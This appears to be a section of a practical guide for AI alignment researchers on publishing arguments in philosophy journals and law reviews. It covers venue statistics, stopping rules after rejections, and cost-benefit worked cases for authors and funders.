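For most papers the author should post the argument or a preprint before submitting, after checking the journal's rules on earlier versions and anonymity. Salib and Goldstein posted *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a paper on legal rights for AI systems, on PhilArchive on 1 August 2024, and it has 1,502 recorded downloads there. The *Virginia Law Review* printed it in 2026, so anyone who relied on the printed version would have waited well over a year longer.

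Friedman (2018), a law professor at New York University, wrote that most law faculty post their work online before submitting it, and that law reviews now serve mainly as an archive.

Submitting to a philosophy journal takes more care. The *Journal of Philosophy* may reject a paper outright if the manuscript reveals who wrote it. *Philosophy of AI*, a newer journal, asks authors to confirm that the paper hasn't been published before or to explain to the editor if it has, according to its *Submissions* page. An author who has posted on a forum can use that explanation to ask whether the post counts as prior publication.

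### 4. Choose the venue

The best general philosophy journal for a paper depends on whether its author mainly wants acceptance, speed or criticism. The table is based on authors' reports to an American Philosophical Association survey about *Philosophical Studies*, *Erkenntnis*, the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, *Inquiry* and *Mind and Language*, which is a specialist journal. The last column is the average wait divided by the acceptance rate, or the months of waiting per acceptance.

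| Journal | Accepted | Months to a verdict | Submissions that got comments | Months of waiting per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inquiry* | 29% | 3.3 | 60% | 11.5 |
| *Philosophical Studies* | 20% | 4.2 | 71% | 20.5 |
| *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* | 14% | 2.9 | 94% | 21.3 |
| *Erkenntnis* | 25% | 5.7 | 98% | 22.4 |
| *Mind and Language* | 16% | 5.1 | 62% | 32.0 |

These figures probably make every journal look better than it is, and those for *Inquiry* and *Mind and Language* come from only about 70 reports each. Still, an author who wants criticism would do better at *Erkenntnis*, where nearly everyone got comments, than at *Inquiry*. An author who needs a publication soon might reasonably choose *Inquiry* instead.

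**Specialist journals.** An argument about whether language models have beliefs or goals could go to *Mind and Language*. Arguments about technology could go to *Minds and Machines*, *Philosophy & Technology*, *AI & Society* or *AI and Ethics*, which is intended to involve practitioners and policymakers as well as academics. The *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy*, which Weinberg announced, accepts work on decision theory and the philosophy of AI and is free for both authors and readers. It would be an obvious place for theorems like Thornley's, but it is too new to have a track record.

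**Special issues.** Submitting to a special issue on the right theme avoids most scope rejections, but the paper is still refereed. According to the call for a *Philosophical Studies* issue on AI companions, in PhilEvents' *CFP*, submissions will get the journal's standard double-blind review, and accepted papers will go online before the issue is complete. Gordon (2025), in *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots*, extended the deadline for another issue of the same journal to 31 October 2025, so a suitable paper finished that December was too late. It makes sense to submit to a special issue that is already open, but not to wait for one.

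Löhr and Vincent Müller founded **Philosophy of AI** because the existing journals all covered subjects beyond AI or beyond philosophy. It is free for authors and readers. In *About the Journal*, the editors say they will decide as fast as they can, avoid unjustified desk rejections and publish figures on how many papers they accept. They prefer articles of about 8,000 words and ask authors to suggest three to five reviewers, which should make it easier to find reviewers who know the alignment literature.

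Its first volume opened with a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne on the ways humanity might survive advanced AI, followed by four commentaries and a reply. One critic, Leonard Dung, pointed out that well-behaved AI systems might restrain dangerous ones, a possibility the paper had left out. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed to add it to their list. They also accepted that their method gives an upper limit on the risk of extinction, though they doubted that this limit was much too high. Readers can see both the objection and the concession, which is almost never possible with an anonymous referee report.

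However, most authors shouldn't expect four commentaries. Cappelen sits on the journal's advisory board, and editors choose the opening paper of a new journal with special care. A hiring committee may also give less credit for an article in a journal it doesn't know.

### Law reviews

An argument about legal duties, rights or liability can go to a law review. Students run most American law reviews, including the most prestigious, and they both choose and edit the articles. At Washington University, for example, a committee of seven student editors makes the initial selection, according to WashU's *Leading the Law Review*.

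Authors can submit to many law reviews at once. An author who gets an offer can ask preferred journals to decide before the offer expires. Scholastica's *Law Review Submissions Insights* (2026), which covers 747 law reviews that use the company's submission system, reports that acceptances in 2025 took 19 days on average and rejections took 47. About 80% of offers came within 25 days. Over half of submissions arrived in the six weeks after 1 February or 1 August, when many journals open.

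Editors made one offer for every 14 rejections, so a single submission had about a 7% chance of an offer. An author who sent a paper to 30 journals at once would have an 87% chance of at least one offer, if the journals decided independently. Most of the answers would arrive within two months, whereas trying 30 philosophy journals one at a time, at 4.2 months each, would take more than ten years.

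The decisions aren't really independent, because every journal judges the same paper. If half of all papers had a 13% chance at each journal and the other half had none, the average would still be about 7%, but a randomly chosen paper would have only a 49% chance of getting an offer from at least one of the 30. Sending out more copies helps a good paper much more than a hopeless one. Lau argues that the system also disadvantages authors who can't afford to submit everywhere.

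*Law-Following AI* shows what kind of alignment argument suits a law review. Cullen O'Keefe first set out the idea in Alignment Forum posts in 2022, then developed it with colleagues into a long article in the *Fordham Law Review* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025). They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to take illegal actions, even when the people they work for order them to. Earlier legal scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal text, so developers could align agents with a broad range of existing laws. They consider this more legitimate than aligning agents with a chosen set of values.

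A forum author would need a lot of time to write an article like *Law-Following AI*. The median article submitted through Scholastica in 2025 had 21,656 words, well over twice the length *Philosophy of AI* prefers. Legal training or a legal co-author would also help. *Law-Following AI* has four authors, and all of them work in law.

Student editors at law reviews aren't specialists, so an acceptance is weak evidence that an alignment argument is correct. *The Coming Law Review Shortage* reports that critics have long complained that students decide in hours or days and treat the author's prestige and the topic's trendiness as signs of quality. Independent researchers also lose the protection of anonymous review, and a famous affiliation may count more with these editors than with other reviewers. O'Keefe and colleagues partly made up for the lack of expert referees by discussing their article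 with outside specialists, including the alignment researchers Richard Ngo and Stephen Casper.

Peter Salib, the law professor who wrote the AI rights paper with Goldstein, weakly favours the student system. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025), he said that dozens of able students may read and argue about a paper, and that they are less likely than philosophy referees to reject it for falling outside a narrow specialism. That is plausible for his paper with Goldstein, which combines contract law with game theory and would have been awkward for specialists in either field.

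A quick decision doesn't mean quick publication. The *Virginia Law Review* had accepted Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* by June 2025, but the printed version cites web pages last checked in April 2026. One advantage of the delay was that Salib and Goldstein could use their introduction to mention AI models released as late as February 2026.

Salib said that almost nobody reads law review articles, including law professors. People use them more like reference books and look up the part they doubt. But courts sometimes cite them, and officials who want a new policy may adopt one that legal scholars have already worked out. Salib's best example is Lina Khan, who criticised the dominant approach to monopolies in a student piece for the *Yale Law Journal* and later became chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Very few law review articles have effects like that, so an author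 should choose this route because the argument is a legal one, not in the hope of having similar influence.

### 5. Set a stopping rule

Authors should decide how many rejections they will accept before they submit, because after a rejection it is tempting to try one more journal. Three is a sensible default for philosophy journals.

At a 20% acceptance rate, the chance that one of the three journals accepts the paper is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The author stops at the first acceptance, so the expected number of submissions is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64, or about 2.4. If each verdict takes 4.2 months, the expected wait is about 10 months, and an author rejected by all three journals waits nearly 13 months. At a 10% acceptance rate, the chance of acceptance falls to 27% and the expected wait rises to about 11 months.

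This reasoning overlooks why an author should stop after three rejections, which is that they are evidence of a weaker paper. In the earlier example, where half of papers have a 35% chance at each journal and half have 5%, a paper's chance falls from 20% at the first journal to 12% after three rejections. If it stayed at 20%, the rejections would be no reason to stop, since the author has already done most of the work.

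The author can compare that chance of acceptance with the work involved. If acceptance is worth 40 working days to the author and each new submission takes five, a third attempt is worthwhile because its expected value is 5.8 days. A fourth is not, because a 12.3% chance of acceptance is worth only 4.9 days. If a new submission takes only two days because the author changes only the formatting, it makes sense to continue for longer.

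A revise and resubmit doesn't count as a rejection. Journals accept most revised papers, so giving up at that point would usually be a mistake. The author should also set a date to stop submitting, even if two journals remain on the list. That might be the date of the vote if the argument is about a bill, or the date companies retire the models if it is about a particular generation of them.

### Three worked cases

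The values below are invented, and anyone using this method should replace them with their own. They assume up to three submissions, each with a 20% chance of acceptance. As in the earlier estimate, preparing the paper for philosophers takes 20 working days, each further submission takes two, and a revision takes ten. The expected effort is about 28 days, because the paper may be accepted before the third submission and needs a revision only about half the time. Referees' comments are worth five days over the three attempts.

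A philosophy postdoc who is looking for a job might give up 80 days of other work for an accepted article. With a 49% chance of acceptance, and comments worth five days, the expected gain is 44 days. An independent researcher with no academic plans might give up only 15 days for an acceptance, which would add a little credibility with strangers, so the expected gain is 12 days.

| Person | Value of acceptance | Expected gain | Expected effort | Decision |
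|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | 80 days | 44 days | 28 days | Submit |
| Postdoc with time for only one verdict | 80 days | 18 days | 22 days | Don't submit |
| Independent researcher | 15 days | 12 days | 28 days | Don't submit |
| Independent researcher whose paper is nearly ready | 15 days | 12 days | 11 days | Submit, but only just |

For the postdoc, the answer depends most on timing. If applications are due in six months, there is time for only one journal decision, and a 20% chance of an article no longer justifies a month of preparation. The postdoc should then look for a faster journal, or submit only if they expect to apply again the following year.

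For the independent researcher, preparation time matters most. The last row assumes only three days of preparation, perhaps because a philosopher is a co-author. That could be realistic, since one researcher who publishes mainly in the sciences and economics reports that a journal article takes only a couple of days longer to draft than a report for their organisation's website. Someone starting with an informal forum post should expect much more work.

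Better criticism could also change the researcher's answer. If referees had a 10% chance of finding a mistake that would otherwise waste 200 days of other people's work, their comments would save another 20 days on average, enough to justify submitting. But asking or paying a philosopher for comments would probably take less time than submitting.

The funder's choice is harder because it affects more people. Suppose a grant pays for 200 working days and a new argument takes 20 days to develop and post. The grant could produce ten arguments. If the researchers also submitted each argument to journals, each would take 48 days, so they would finish about four, and journals would accept two. For the journal plan to do as well, each acceptance would have to add as much value as nearly three extra arguments.

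That seems too much to expect from better wording or a few more citations, but it could be reasonable if journal articles bring new people into the field. If each accepted article had a 5% chance of attracting an academic who went on to produce 60 comparable arguments, the article would add three arguments on average, and funding journal papers would be slightly better than funding more research. If the academic had time for only 20 before much more powerful AI arrived, the article would add one on average, and funding more research would be clearly better.

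A funder can judge each argument separately. If acceptance doubles an argument's value, paying for the attempt is worthwhile only when the argument is nearly three times as valuable as the average one. So a funder might pay for ten posted arguments and then offer to fund another month of work on a journal version of the best one or two.

### 6. Put useful comments into the public version

When a referee report arrives, the author should first correct any real mistakes it identifies in the preprint or forum post, whatever the journal decided. Most readers will see that version, and a rejected author who leaves it unchanged wastes the most useful part of the process. Adding a dated note lets readers who saw the old argument see what changed.

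The public version doesn't have to reflect every referee comment. It needs to change if a referee shows that a premise is false or that a key term has two meanings. If the referee wants a longer discussion of a debate that matters only to that journal's readers, the author can add it to the submission only. If the author can't answer a good objection, it is better to state it openly than to hope the next referee misses it.

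### 7. Check who used it after a year

A year after publication, the author should reread the sentence from the first step and check whether the person it names has done anything. An index that covers every field will probably find more citations than PhilArchive. If the sentence names engineers or officials, the author may learn more by asking five of them.

The response to O'Keefe and colleagues' article offers two examples of what to look for. More than forty scholars from law, computer science and related fields met in August 2025 to discuss law-following AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). The article needed that mixed audience, but three of the article's four authors work at the institute, so the meeting is weak evidence that it attracted strangers. Hernandez Delgado's critical reply, *The Law-Following AI Framework*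 (2025), is better evidence because it examines both the proposal's legal foundations and its technical limits. Neither the meeting nor the reply shows that an AI company has changed how it trains a model.

The author should use the result more to decide where to send the next paper than to judge the last decision, because a single paper can go unread through bad luck. If an author has published three papers for engineers in philosophy journals and no engineer has used any of them, the author should send the fourth somewhere else.

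### Signs of a bad choice

An author can often tell sooner than a year that a journal was the wrong choice:

- The paper keeps shrinking to suit referees. According to Salib, Goldstein complains that peer review pushes philosophers towards narrow questions that a handful of specialists find interesting. If the latest draft no longer supports the sentence from the first step, the author should withdraw it or write a separate paper.
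- Only philosophers cite an argument that was meant for engineers. More philosophical citations won't fix this, but a short version with a concrete example from model training might.
- The author has stopped updating the public version because the journal version might change again.
- Rewriting for journals has taken longer than working out the argument did, and the referees haven't found anything wrong with it.
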